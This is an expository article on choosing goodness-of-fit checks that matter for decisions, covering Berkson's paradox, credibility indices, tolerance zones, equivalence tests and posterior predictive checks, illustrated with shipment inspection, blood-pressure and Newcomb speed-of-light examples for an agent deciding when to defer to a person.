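# Choosing model checks that matter for the decision when every model fails a strong enough test

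## Why a strong enough test rejects every model

A predictive model assigns probabilities to things nobody has observed yet, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a shipment contains faulty parts. A software agent can act on such a model without a person reviewing each decision. Designers often let the agent defer, which means handing a decision to a person or to a simpler, more cautious rule. That person or rule is called the fallback. Deferring delays the decision, and a person's time costs money.

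Every practical model is an approximation, and a general test of fit rejects any approximation once there is enough data. Statisticians have known this since at least 1938. An agent that hands over control whenever its model fails such a test would therefore end up deferring on everything, however good its model, and collecting more data would only make this happen sooner.

### Testing a model

A model is misspecified when the true process is not among the possibilities the model allows. For example, a model in which faults occur independently at a rate of exactly 1% is misspecified if the true rate is 1.1%, or if the rate is 1% but faults come in clusters.

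A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the data are improbable if the model is exactly true. The analyst first picks a test quantity, which is a feature of the data to compare with the model, such as the mean, the smallest value or the share of faulty shipments. The analyst then computes a p-value, which the American Statistical Association (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*) informally defines as the probability, under the model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Perkins, Tygert and Ward (2018), in *Significance testing without truth*, describe how to compute it by simulation. The analyst fits the model, draws many artificial data sets from the fitted model, refits the model to each of them, and measures how far each data set lies from its own fit. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that lie at least as far from their fits as the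 real data set does from its own.

The significance level is the p-value below which the analyst rejects the model. By convention it is usually 5%, so the test rejects an exactly true model one time in twenty. Power is the probability that the test rejects a model that is false in a given way, at a given sample size.

Perkins and colleagues argue that a significance test gauges only whether the gap between a model and the data is larger than chance would produce. It cannot settle whether the model is true, and that question is already answered for a model everyone knows is false. The test is still worth running on fifty observations, because a large gap may be due to chance. With a million observations, chance is seldom a plausible explanation, so the test has little left to rule out.

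### Berkson's paradox

Joseph Berkson described the problem in a 1938 article on the chi-square goodness-of-fit test, in a passage reprinted in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (Lindsay and Liu, 2009). He had noticed that p-values tend to be small when the numbers in the data are large. He then claimed, in what he called a dogmatic statement, that fitting a normal curve to any real measurements of physical quantities will produce a p-value that is small "beyond any usual limit of significance" if there are enough measurements, on the order of 200,000. Statisticians agree that a large sample is better than a small one. But if they already know what the test will show on a large sample, that test "is no test at all", and they have no reason to run it on a smaller one.

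Berkson was generalizing from experience, but the causes of misfit are easy to see. Real measurements have bounds and the normal curve has none, as the econometrics software company Estima points out in *Diagnostics in Large Samples*. A few outliers can make a test reject a model that captures the true signal in the rest of the data, according to *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2024). Even rounding can lead to rejection. Lindsay and Liu tested the heights of 2,603 women, recorded in centimetres to one decimal place, and the normal curve passed with a p-value above 0.10. When they rounded the same heights to whole centimetres, the p-value dropped to 0.000.

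The best-known version of this point comes from the British statistician George Box, who wrote "All models are wrong" in a 1976 paper. The full version, "All models are wrong, but some are useful", comes from a 1978 conference talk published the following year, according to SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025). Box also wrote in the 1976 paper that the scientist "must be alert to what is importantly wrong", which is more useful to someone designing an agent, since goodness-of-fit tests don't measure how important an error is.

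The arithmetic behind the paradox is short. For Pearson's chi-square test, the analyst sorts *n* observations into cells and compares the count in each cell with the count that the model predicts. The statistic is the sum, over cells, of the squared gap divided by the predicted count. Call the true probability of a cell *t* and the model's probability *m*. The predicted count is *nm*. The actual count varies around *nt* with variance *nt*(1 − *t*), so the squared gap is on average

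*nt*(1 − *t*) + *n*²(*t* − *m*)².

Dividing by *nm* gives the cell's average contribution to the statistic:

*t*(1 − *t*)/*m* + *n*(*t* − *m*)²/*m*.

The part on the left is noise and does not depend on *n*. The part on the right is signal, and its sum over the cells is *n* times *D*², where *D*² is the sum of (*t* − *m*)²/*m*, a squared distance between truth and model. The critical value, which the statistic must exceed for rejection, depends only on the significance level and the number of cells. So unless *D*² is exactly zero, the average of the statistic eventually exceeds the critical value as *n* grows. The scatter of the statistic around its average grows only like the square root of *n*, so the power then approaches 1.

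The same relation implies that the sample size needed to reject a model with a given power is inversely proportional to the square of the model's distance from the truth. A test therefore needs about four times as much data to reject a model with half the error.

Estima's documentation shows this with a different test of normality, on simulated data from a distribution with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve. It describes the difference as barely distinguishable in any meaningful way. The normal model passed at 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observations, but at 5,000 the p-value was 0.014. At 100,000 the test statistic was 96.5, against a critical value of 5.99.

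### An example with shipments

Suppose an agent approves incoming shipments. Under its model, 1% of them are faulty, but the true rate is 1.1%. Approving a faulty shipment costs 100, and asking a person to inspect one costs 5. Assume for now that the person never makes a mistake.

There are two cells, faulty and sound, and the squared distance is 0.001²/0.01 + 0.001²/0.99, or about 0.000101. With two cells and a 5% level, the critical value is 3.84. The signal reaches 3.84 at 3.84/0.000101, or about 38,000 shipments, where the test rejects the model half the time. The formula in *Sample sizes required*, a page of the engineering statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also gives 38,000, and about 108,000 for a test that rejects nine times in ten.

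| Shipments tested | Signal (*n* times *D*²) | Chance that a 5% test rejects the model | Average loss per approved shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 7% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 18% | 1.1 |
| 38,000 | 3.8 | 50% | 1.1 |
| 108,000 | 10.9 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 101 | nearly 100% | 1.1 |

The right-hand column, which matters most to whoever pays for the mistakes, is the same in every row. Approving a shipment costs 100 × 0.011 = 1.1 on average, compared with 1.0 under the model, while asking costs 5. Approving is therefore the better choice at any fault rate below 5%. The excess loss, meaning the extra expected loss from acting on the model compared with the best available choice, is zero. An agent that handed over the decision whenever the model was rejected would spend 500,000 on inspections over the next 100,000 shipments to avoid faults with an expected cost of 110,000.

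An error large enough to change the choice would have shown up much sooner. If the true fault rate were 5%, the test would need about 170 shipments for 90% power, according to the NIST formula with its small-sample correction. By shipment 38,000 the agent has ample evidence that the rate is far from 5%, and the test is now detecting a difference that affects no decision.

With little data, the same test often fails to reject a model whose error matters to the decision. Suppose the true rate is 6%, so approving costs 6 and the agent ought to ask. After 20 shipments, a test of the 1% model at the 5% level misses the problem about two times in three. Wasserstein and Lazar warn that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough, and that large effects may produce unimpressive p-values if the sample is small. An agent that defers only when the test rejects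 its model is therefore most likely to trust the model when it has little data to support it.

### The basic rule for deferring

An agent should defer when the expected loss of acting exceeds the cost of deferring plus the expected loss under the fallback. In the research on machine learning this is Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state it for a fixed model and a fixed expert. For a given input, the system defers if

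(expected loss of the model's decision) − (expected loss of the expert's decision) ≥ *c*,

where *c* is the cost of calling the expert.

The expert's own loss is easy to forget. Soen and colleagues distinguish learning to defer, which accounts for this loss, from the older problem of learning to reject, in which the system abstains and nobody models what happens to the case afterwards. Including the expert's loss changes the answer for the shipments. Suppose the inspector misses one faulty shipment in five. The loss from asking is then 5 plus a fifth of the loss from approving, and the fault rate above which asking is worthwhile rises from 5% to 6.25%. If the inspector missed every fault, asking would never be worthwhile.

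The rule doesn't depend on whether the model is true. With a loss of 5 from asking, if 8% of shipments were faulty and the model had that figure exactly right, the agent should ask about every shipment, even though the model would deserve to pass any test. With the same loss and a fault rate of 1.1%, it should approve every shipment, even though the model fails. If the loss from asking were 0.5, it should ask about every shipment at a fault rate of 1%. The result of a test of fit is therefore a poor substitute for comparing losses, and Wasserstein and Lazar advise against basing business or policy decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

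The expectations in Chow's rule use the true probabilities, but the agent has only its model's. If the model's fault rate is 1% and the true rate is 6%, the agent will follow the rule and approve everything. The agent therefore needs a check from outside the model to find out whether the model's error is large enough, and of the right kind, to push the difference in losses across *c*.

### When "always defer" does not follow

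Permanent deferral depends on a fixed significance level, a growing amount of data, a model that stays the same, and a test sensitive to the model's error.

Tightening the significance level as data accumulate can delay rejection. Estima compares the fixed 5% level with the Bayesian information criterion, a rule for choosing between models in which the threshold for rejection rises with the logarithm of the sample size. In its simulated example, the rule narrowly keeps the normal curve at 10,000 observations and rejects it at 100,000. Applied to the shipments, a logarithmic threshold roughly triples the point of even odds, from about 38,000 to about 115,000. Rejection still comes eventually, because a logarithm grows far more slowly than *n*. To prevent it for good, the threshold would have to rise in proportion to *n*, but that amounts to putting a fixed limit on *D*², which tests whether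 the model is close rather than whether it is true.

Throwing data away does not help much either. An agent that tests only its latest 1,000 shipments limits the power against the 1.1% rate to 7% per test, but it repeats the test, and each run at the 5% level has a one in twenty chance of rejecting a perfect model. After 14 separate batches, the chance of at least one rejection is above one half. If a single rejection hands over control permanently, the agent will end up always deferring, even when its model is exactly right.

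Lindsay and Liu write that "we are doomed to reject any fixed model", but the agent can revise its model. Re-estimating the fault rate at 1.1% would remove that particular error, though the agent would still assume that faults are independent. If they cluster by supplier or season, a test for clustering will detect this next.

A real data set, larger than Berkson's 200,000, shows that sensitivity depends on the choice of test. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 videotaped coin flips by 48 people using 44 kinds of coin. The obvious model is that each flip is fifty-fifty. It fits the share of heads very well, since 175,421 flips, or 50.01%, landed heads, a small fraction of a standard error from one half. But a physical model of coin tossing predicts that a coin wobbles in the air and lands slightly more often on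 the side that faced up at the start. In the same flips, the coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%, which is about nine standard errors above one half. When the starting side is chosen at random, a test on the share of heads has no power to detect the wobble at any sample size. Earlier experimenters, including Karl Pearson with 24,000 flips, could not have found the effect, mostly because nobody had recorded which side started up.

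Whether the error matters depends on who is using the coin. For two football captains who cannot see how the referee is holding it, assuming fifty-fifty works as well as knowing the true probability. A gambler who can see the starting side and bets on it at even odds would gain, on average, about 1.5 for every 100 staked.

### Three repairs

One repair is to choose a test quantity that reflects how the model will be used. For the captains, that is the share of heads, and for the gambler, it is the share of same-side landings. This takes little effort and often works well. But it doesn't address sample size, so Berkson's paradox still arises when the model gets the chosen feature slightly wrong, as it does with the fault rate in the shipment example.

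The check can also come from the loss. For the shipments this means comparing the fault rate with 5%, where the choice changes, and forgetting about 1%. Such a decision-relevant check raises an alarm only for errors that could change the choice or add materially to the loss. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to probability models that researchers use in reconstructing images, including medical scans. The authors expect always to reject their models given enough data, and they count an error in the model as a problem only if it confounds a decision further down the line. They list four kinds that they are willing to accept:

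- errors too small to affect the reconstruction much
- errors that the measurements themselves will correct
- errors that damage the picture without touching the conclusion that someone draws from it
- errors that could mislead but are easy to put right

A check built this way is limited to one decision. If the price of an inspection falls from 5 to 1, the fault rate at which the choice changes falls from 5% to 1%, and the difference between 1% and 1.1% could then affect the choice.

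Finally, one can set a tolerance, a size of error that the test accepts. Kania, Manole and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses*, study tests that replace the hypothesis "the data come from this distribution" with "the data come from some distribution within a set distance of it". Such tests are useful to particle physicists, who look for new physics by testing collision data against the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. Their predictions come from simulators that are slightly off, so a rejection may reflect simulator error rather than new physics. The wider the tolerance, the less able the test is to detect errors just beyond it. The analyst also has to choose the width. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed tolerance zones around a model as early as 1954, in reply to Berkson, but, as Lindsay and Liu note, they said little about how wide to make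 them.

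## Blood-pressure readings: how much error to accept

Lindsay and Liu wanted to grade a model in a way that did not depend on sample size. Their main example comes from a New Zealand data set with the blood pressures of 10,529 people aged 35 to 84. They used only the readings of 1,239 women, because the full group would probably need a mixture of several normal curves. On a plot that compares them with a normal curve, the women's readings lie close to a straight line except in the tails. Lindsay and Liu expected many statisticians to be happy with the normal model.

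The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test nevertheless rejects that model, with a p-value of 0.0016. The test measures the largest gap, across all possible readings, between the share of women at or below a reading and the share that the fitted curve predicts. With 1,239 readings, even a small gap leads to rejection.

### The credibility index

Lindsay and Liu then asked how many readings it takes before the test rejects the model half the time. They call this number the model credibility index, and they found it by resampling:

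1. Treat the 1,239 readings as the whole population.
2. Draw a smaller number of readings, *m*, at random, putting each one back before the next draw.
3. Fit a normal curve to the *m* readings and test it at the 5% level.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The share of rejections estimates the power of the test at size *m*.
5. Adjust *m* until the test rejects about half the time.

With samples of 315 readings, the test rejected the normal curve 499 times out of 1,000, so the index is 315. With 100 readings the power was only 13%, so someone who tested these women's readings a hundred at a time would seldom find out that they were not normally distributed. The power reached 90% at 695 readings.

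The index depends on the test. It is 220 for the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how well the sorted readings line up with those of a typical normal sample, and 240 for the chi-square test. Of the three tests, the model scores best on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, perhaps because that test is less sensitive in the tails than in the centre, and the tails are where these readings stray from the curve.

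The index is inversely proportional to the squared distance between model and truth. For the chi-square test, if *k* is the signal at which the test rejects half the time, the index is roughly

*N*\* = *k*/*D*².

So the 1% model of the shipments has an index of about 38,000. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test follows the same pattern, because the gaps that chance produces shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. Lindsay and Liu therefore compare indices by their square roots. The square roots for the three tests are 17.7, 14.8 and 15.5, which they consider very similar.

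They also use the logistic curve as a reference point. It is bell-shaped like the normal curve but has somewhat heavier tails, and samples from it have an index of about 485 under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The blood pressures are therefore further from normal than a logistic sample is.

The figure of 315 is less certain if the 1,239 women are a sample from a larger population. Lindsay and Liu warn that the estimated power is quite uncertain when the data set is less than about ten times the size of the resamples, and here it is about four times. In a simulation with 1,000 logistic observations, resampling gave an average estimate of 66% for the power at 485 observations, when the true power was 50%. Overestimating the power makes the index too low. Drawing without replacement removed nearly all of the bias but made the estimates even more scattered.

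A low index can also reflect an error that makes no practical difference. For example, the women's heights passed the same test when given to one decimal place but failed it in whole centimetres. Adult women's heights typically have a standard deviation of around 7 cm, so nearly 6% of the women share each whole-centimetre value near the average. The share of women at or below a given height therefore jumps by almost 6 percentage points at each of these values, while the normal curve rises smoothly, leaving a gap of nearly 3 points at each jump. With 2,603 women, a gap of less than 2 points is enough for the test to reject a fitted normal curve. But rounding changed each height by at most half a centimetre, which would make no difference to someone ordering uniforms.

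### Tolerance zones

The older approach is to decide in advance how much error is acceptable. Hodges and Lehmann, in *Testing the Approximate Validity of Statistical Hypotheses* (1954, reprinted in 2012), separated statistical significance from what they called material significance. Formally, their tests compare two hypotheses:

*H*₀: *d*(*P*, *M*) ≤ *c*, against *H*₁: *d*(*P*, *M*) > *c*.

Here *P* is the true distribution, *M* is the model, *d* is a measure of distance and *c* is the tolerance. As data accumulate, the test rejects a model whose distance from the truth exceeds *c* and keeps one whose distance is smaller, so Berkson's paradox no longer arises. One of their tests checks whether the means of two groups differ by more than a stated amount, which statisticians also call a test for a relevant difference.

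*Building and using semiparametric tolerance regions for parametric multinomial models* (Liu and Lindsay, 2009), a companion to the credibility index paper, develops this idea. It surrounds a family of models with a "tube" containing every distribution within distance *c* of some member. Distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, defined here as the average, under the model, of the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability to the true probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

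They applied the method to two tables of counts, one classifying people by hair and eye colour and the other by income and number of children. The model for both tables assumes that the two characteristics are independent.

| | Hair and eye colour | Income and children |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 592 | 25,263 |
| Ordinary test statistic | 146.4 | 569.4 |
| Value needed to reject at 5% | 16.9 | 21.0 |
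| Estimated KL divergence, in nats | 0.136 | 0.011 |
| Lower 95% confidence limit | 0.101 | 0.010 |
| Credibility index | 32 | 425 |

The ordinary test rejects independence in both the hair and eye colour table and the income and children table. Its statistic is almost four times as large for income and children because that sample is large, even though that table is about twelve times closer to independence by KL divergence. A tolerance of 0.05 nats would reject independence for hair and eye colour but not for income and children. A tolerance of 0.005 nats would reject it for both.

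Few people know how large 0.05 nats is. Liu and Lindsay suggest taking the square root. In these tables, the result is close to an older index, the smallest share of the population that the model cannot describe. That share is about 30% for hair and eye colour and 10% for income and children. They add that it would not be surprising if a tenth of the people in the income table were misclassified, and that this could explain the misfit.

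Ordinary tests already tolerate a little error, but the tolerance shrinks as data accumulate. Kania and colleagues calculated this tolerance for an idealized problem with noisy measurements of many quantities at once, where the distance is the sum of the absolute errors. With *q* quantities, a well-chosen test can tolerate an error of order √*q*/√*n* without losing power. The chi-square test can tolerate only the fourth root of *q* divided by √*n*, which for 10,000 quantities is about a tenth as much, ignoring constants. Both limits go to zero as the sample size *n* grows, so an agent that keeps collecting data needs a fixed tolerance. *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* similarly points out that a common notion of robustness covers only sufficiently small errors and guarantees nothing about an error of fixed size.

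### Adequate approximation

In *On p-values*, Davies (2016) treats a model as an adequate approximation if typical data sets simulated from it look like the real one. The analyst must define "look like" in numbers. For a normal curve, Davies uses the mean, the variance, the most extreme value and the overall distance between the data and the curve. Each test applies to one curve with a stated mean and standard deviation, and the curves that pass on all four features form the approximation region.

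Davies applies this to measurements of copper in drinking water, assuming a legal limit of 2.1 milligrams per litre. A standard t-test of the hypothesis that the true level is at or above the limit gives a p-value of 0.0004. Davies's method, which also requires the normal curve to resemble the data in other respects, gives 0.045. Davies then lowers the smallest measurement from 1.7 to 0.7. This should make a breach less plausible, but the t-test's p-value rises to 0.015 because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. Under Davies's method, the p-value falls to 0.0002 because hardly any normal curve with a mean of 2.1 could produce such data.

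If the data are far enough from normal, the region is empty, which means no normal curve is adequate. A confidence interval is never empty, so it doesn't show when this happens, and the analyst may read a narrow one as a sign of precision even when the model fits badly.

Davies's definition still depends on the sample size, because the range of typical results narrows as samples grow. For one set of 189 observations, no member of the chosen family was adequate, even at an extremely lenient setting. Davies then applied Lindsay and Liu's idea by drawing smaller samples from the data. Half the samples of about 40 observations had an adequate model.

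### Putting the burden of proof on the model

Like an ordinary test, a test for a relevant difference often keeps a bad model when there is little data. An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses:

*H*₀: *d*(*P*, *M*) ≥ *δ*, against *H*₁: *d*(*P*, *M*) < *δ*.

The tolerance *δ* is called the equivalence margin. Rejecting *H*₀ now counts in the model's favour, and if the model's error is at or beyond the margin, a test at the 5% level approves it at most one time in twenty. Analysts usually run an ordinary test instead, perhaps at the 10% level to be careful, and keep the model if the test does not reject it. Wellek (2021), in *Testing for goodness rather than lack of fit of continuous probability distributions*, points out that this practice does not control the risk of approving a bad model.

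Wellek's test uses the same distance as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the largest gap between two cumulative curves. It covers one family of errors, in which the true cumulative curve is the model's curve raised to a power *θ*. A perfect model has *θ* = 1, and a margin of 0.10 corresponds to values of *θ* between about 0.76 and 1.31. The table gives the chance that a model that is exactly right passes the test.

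| Observations | Margin 0.10 | Margin 0.15 | Margin 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 11% | 21% |
| 20 | 10% | 25% | 57% |
| 50 | 29% | 79% | 97% |
| 100 | 72% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 200 | 97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With ten observations and a margin of 0.10, the model passes only if the estimate of *θ* falls between 0.98 and 1.04, and even a perfect model usually fails. With 200 observations the range is 0.86 to 1.17, and it keeps widening towards the limits of the margin as observations are added. More data therefore makes a good model more likely to pass. In the long run, every model in this family passes if its error is inside the margin and fails if its error is outside it.

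For the shipments, the margin is a fault rate of 5%, the point at which asking becomes the better choice. Suppose a person inspects the first 153 shipments, and the agent may take over if no more than three are faulty. If the fault rate were 5%, the shipments would pass this test slightly less than 5% of the time. At the actual rate of 1.1%, they would pass 91% of the time, so the test can usually show that the rate is low enough for the agent to act. The inspections cost 765, while approving the same shipments unseen would cost about 168 in expected losses, so the test adds about 600 to the expected cost.

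### Where the tolerance comes from

The margin of 5% came from the price of an inspection and the cost of a fault. None of the methods above supplies a margin. Hodges and Lehmann compared choosing *c* to choosing the alternative against which a test should have a given power, and that is no easier. Liu and Lindsay cite the statisticians Holger Dette and Axel Munk, who considered choosing the margin one of the "most difficult tasks". Wellek uses customary margins between 0.05 and 0.25.

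Particle physicists have a more principled way to set their tolerance for error. As Kania and colleagues explain, the physicists base it on specific flaws in their simulators, such as approximate calculations and parameters estimated in earlier studies. That gives an estimate of how wrong the model may be, but an agent's designer also needs to know how much error would cause harm. A regulator can also impose a limit, as bank supervisors do for trading models.

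A general-purpose distance can be too lenient for one use and too strict for another. With a margin of 0.10, the normal curve can misstate the share of women above any given blood pressure by up to 10 percentage points. If a clinic used the curve to predict that 10% of women would need treatment, the true share could be anywhere from zero to 20%. The clinic might want a margin of 2 points instead. At that margin, Wellek's method would need about 3,700 readings, three times as many as Lindsay and Liu had, to have a 90% chance of approving even a perfect model.

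The Danish statistician Georg Rasch saw this difficulty in 1973, in conference remarks reprinted as *All Statistical Models are Wrong!* Per Martin-Löf had proposed a measure of how much of the information in the data a model loses, and a scale for judging the result. Rasch liked the measure but feared the scale would bring "new horrors of conventional limits". He preferred to work out what damage the model would do in a specified use. In his example, the textbook model of a pendulum without friction soon goes wrong, but adding a term for friction makes it accurate for days. Geophysicists measuring gravity to seven decimals did not need the further correction for air resistance.

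### The objection that assumptions come first

The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *All Models Are False* (2018), and the econometrician Aris Spanos object to using that slogan as an excuse for not checking models. Mayo accepts that every model is strictly false and asks only that it be adequate for the problem. But p-values and confidence intervals are calculated from the model's assumptions, and if those assumptions are badly wrong, so are the stated error rates.

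Spanos (2023), in *Statistical Model Validation*, illustrates this with 10,000 simulated data sets. In each, one variable depends on another with a slope of 0.5 and also follows a trend over time, which the analyst's model leaves out. A test at the 5% level should reject the true intercept one time in twenty. It did so 77% of the time with 50 observations, rising to 97% with 100. The estimated slope averaged almost 2, and the test rejected the true slope every time. Yet the model appeared to explain 98% of the variation or more, compared with 25% in a parallel simulation where the model was correct.

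Mayo retells a real example from Spanos, a regression that uses the number of pairs of shoes his grandmother owned to predict the population of the United States from 1955 to 1989. It explains 99.5% of the variation, but the errors do not look random, and a simple test of randomness gives a p-value of about 0.02. Once the model includes a time trend and the values from the two previous years, the number of shoes contributes nothing detectable (p = 0.823).

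Svend Kreiner argues, in a note printed with Rasch's remarks, that someone who wants to keep using a model that has failed a test must provide evidence that it is adequate for the purpose. It is not enough to reply that models are always rejected when there is enough data. Someone could use the same reply to defend the shoe regression just as well as the blood-pressure curve.

An equivalence test answers Kreiner directly, because a model passes only if there is positive evidence that its error is small, whereas it can pass a test for a relevant difference simply because there is little data. Davies quotes the statistician Peter Huber, who called it "logically inadmissible" to act as if a model were true because a test had failed to reject it. Davies's solution is to make the check part of the inference, so that the analyst cannot check a model once and then forget that it is an approximation.

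Checking assumptions first still requires a tolerance. Spanos requires the actual error rates to be close to the stated ones, so someone has to decide whether 6% is close enough to 5%. His examples involve errors large enough to show up in a few dozen observations. They are a good reason to test models on small data sets, but they do not settle what to do when a very large data set reveals a tiny error.

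Mayo and Spanos are more convincing about the order of the checks. Mayo notes that tests of a distribution's shape assume independent observations, so an analyst should not start with them. The same applies to the credibility index and Wellek's equivalence test. The index draws blood-pressure readings at random, which scrambles their order, so it would not reveal a drift in the readings as an instrument aged.

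Mayo's example of dependence comes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who modelled the number of moth larvae on plots of a field. His first model assumed that each larva was placed independently of the others, and it fitted badly because moths lay their eggs in batches and the larvae crawl slowly. His next model allowed for clusters and, though still not strictly true, was good enough for pest control. Faulty shipments may cluster too. If the first 153 all come from one careful supplier, finding three faults or fewer is weak evidence about the next supplier, and the 5% limit on wrongly approving the model no longer holds.

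## Newcomb's speed-of-light data: which feature to test

Before setting a tolerance, someone has to decide which error to measure. The distances in the blood-pressure example cover the whole curve, but most decisions depend on only one or two of its features. The choice of feature matters for Newcomb's 66 speed-of-light measurements, because the same normal curve passes on some features and fails badly on others.

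In 1882 the astronomer Simon Newcomb timed light on a round trip of 7,442 metres between his laboratory beside the Potomac and a mirror at the foot of the Washington Monument. The data give each time as a deviation from 24,800 nanoseconds, so a reading of 28 means 24,828. Of the 66 readings, 64 lie between 16 and 40, and the other two are −2 and −44. The mean is 26.2 and the standard deviation is 10.7.

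The textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*, by Andrew Gelman, John Carlin, Hal Stern and Donald Rubin, uses these readings to teach model checking. It models them as independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*.

### The posterior predictive check

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes what values the parameters might have before the data come in. The data turn it into a posterior distribution. For Newcomb's readings the book uses a prior that is flat in *μ* and in the logarithm of *σ*, so the posterior depends almost entirely on the data. A posterior predictive check then has four steps:

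1. Draw a mean and a standard deviation from the posterior.
2. Simulate 66 readings from the normal curve with those parameters.
3. Compute the test quantity for the simulated readings and for the real ones.
4. Repeat many times and see where the real value falls among the simulated ones.

If *y* is the real data, *y*′ a simulated data set and *T* the test quantity, the posterior predictive p-value is

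*p* = Pr(*T*(*y*′) ≥ *T*(*y*) | *y*).

A value near 0 means the real quantity is unusually large for the model, and a value near 1 means it is unusually small.

Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, extended the method to quantities that depend on the parameters *θ* as well as the data:

*p* = Pr(*D*(*y*′, *θ*) ≥ *D*(*y*, *θ*) | *y*).

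For each draw of *θ*, the analyst computes *D* once with the real data and once with the simulated data. The p-value is the share of draws in which the simulated value is at least as large as the real one. The book uses a quantity of this kind to check whether the middle of the data is symmetric. The quantity is the distance from *μ* to the sixth-largest reading (36) minus the distance from *μ* to the sixth-smallest (20). The same simulations can be used for any number of test quantities, so trying another takes little extra work.

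### Four checks of the same model

| Test quantity | Newcomb's readings | Typical simulated data | p-value | A decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest reading | −44 | about 0 | above 0.999999 | How far off a single reading might be |
| Variance | 115 | about 115 | 0.5 | How many readings to average |
| Asymmetry | 3.6 | about 0 | 0.208 | Whether the mean and median are interchangeable |
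| Width of the middle half | 7 | about 14.5 | above 0.99 | What range to quote for an ordinary reading |

The model clearly fails a check on the smallest reading, −44. *BDA lecture 8a*, a set of slides based on the book, shows −44 far outside a histogram of simulated minimums but gives no p-value. Under the fitted model, a new reading follows a t distribution centred on 26.2, and −44 is about 6.5 standard deviations below that. The chance that any of 66 simulated readings falls so low is less than one in a million.

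The variance passes, as it would for any data set, because the p-value under the book's prior is always exactly 0.5. The posterior draw of *σ*² is the real variance multiplied by 65 and divided by a chi-square variable with 65 degrees of freedom. The simulated variance is that draw multiplied by a second, independent chi-square variable with the same degrees of freedom and divided by 65. The ratio of simulated to real variance is therefore a ratio of two independent variables with the same distribution, so it is equally likely to be above or below 1.

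The book reports a p-value of 0.26 for the asymmetry, based on 200 simulations, and concludes that the asymmetry "can easily be explained by sampling variation". Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, repeated the calculation with a million simulations and got 0.208. The standard error with 200 simulations is about 0.03, so the book's figure is somewhat high, but simulation noise could explain the difference. A normal approximation also gives about 0.21.

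The book's symmetry check does not test the width of the middle half of the readings. That half runs from 24 to 31, a width of 7 nanoseconds, while the fitted curve predicts a width of about 14.5. The two outliers cause this mismatch by more than doubling the standard deviation, which is 5.1 without them.

The normal model can still be used when the goal is to average many readings, because the standard error of an average depends on the variance and on whether the readings are independent, and hardly on the shape of the distribution. It is unsuitable for predicting the next reading. Its 95% range runs from about 5 to 48, nearly twice as wide as the range of the 64 ordinary readings, yet a reading like −44 falls far outside it.

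### Why using the data twice weakens the check

The check uses the same readings to fit the model and to test it. An unusual reading pulls the fitted parameters towards itself, which makes the simulated data sets look more like the real one. The −44 is extreme enough to stand out anyway, but the −2 is not. Although the −2 lies nearly 6 standard deviations below the mean of the 64 ordinary readings, the curve fitted to all 66 produces a minimum at least that low in roughly a quarter of simulated data sets.

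An ordinary p-value is uniform if the model is true, so it falls below 0.05 one time in twenty, but posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around 0.5. Hjort and colleagues prove that this p-value converges to 0.5 as data accumulate for the broad class of quantities that measure how far the fitted parameters lie from the true ones. They warn that a p-value of 0.28 may be very surprising in one problem while 0.06 is unremarkable in another.

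They propose to calibrate the p-value. The analyst simulates many data sets from the prior and the model, runs the whole check on each, and finds how often the p-value is as low as the one observed. A flat prior cannot generate data sets, but the result for the asymmetry of a normal sample doesn't depend on the mean or standard deviation, so the analyst can simulate from any normal distribution. A normal approximation then converts the p-value of 0.208 to a calibrated value of about 0.06. The asymmetry is therefore harder to dismiss than the book suggests, although it has little to do with the middle of the data. The two outliers pull the mean down from 27.75 to 26.2, and the sixth-largest and sixth-smallest readings are almost equally far from 27.75.

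Statisticians disagree about whether the clustering is a defect. Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, defends it with an example in which a single observation of 500 comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior for the mean is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 100. The posterior predictive p-value for the observation is 0.486, and the calibrated one is 0.0000003. The calibrated value correctly indicates that the prior was wrong. But the posterior for the mean is concentrated very close to 500, as it should be, so anyone who uses only the posterior has no reason to worry.

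Gelman also gives an example where the clustering does harm. Out of 1,000 values, 990 are missing, and the analyst fills them in from the model before testing whether the full set is skewed. The model will almost never fail this check, even if the ten real values are badly skewed, because the other 990 came from the model itself.

In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (Gelman, 2014), Gelman and Greenland, an epidemiologist, disagree about whether the aim of a check is to reject a model with a specified probability or to explore how it misfits. Although an analyst who looks at plots can manage without calibration, an agent that defers whenever a p-value crosses a threshold needs it, because its designer has to know how often it will raise a false alarm.

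### Held-out and split data

Another way to avoid using the data twice is to fit the model to one part of the data and test it on the rest. Wang (2026), in *Model Criticism via Stochastic Optimization*, credits Moran and co-authors (2024) and Li and Huggins (2026) with checks that split the data this way. The analyst draws parameters from the posterior given the first part, simulates replacements for the second part, and compares the test quantity between the real and simulated data. Because the held-out readings did not affect the fit, the p-value is uniform again if the model is true.

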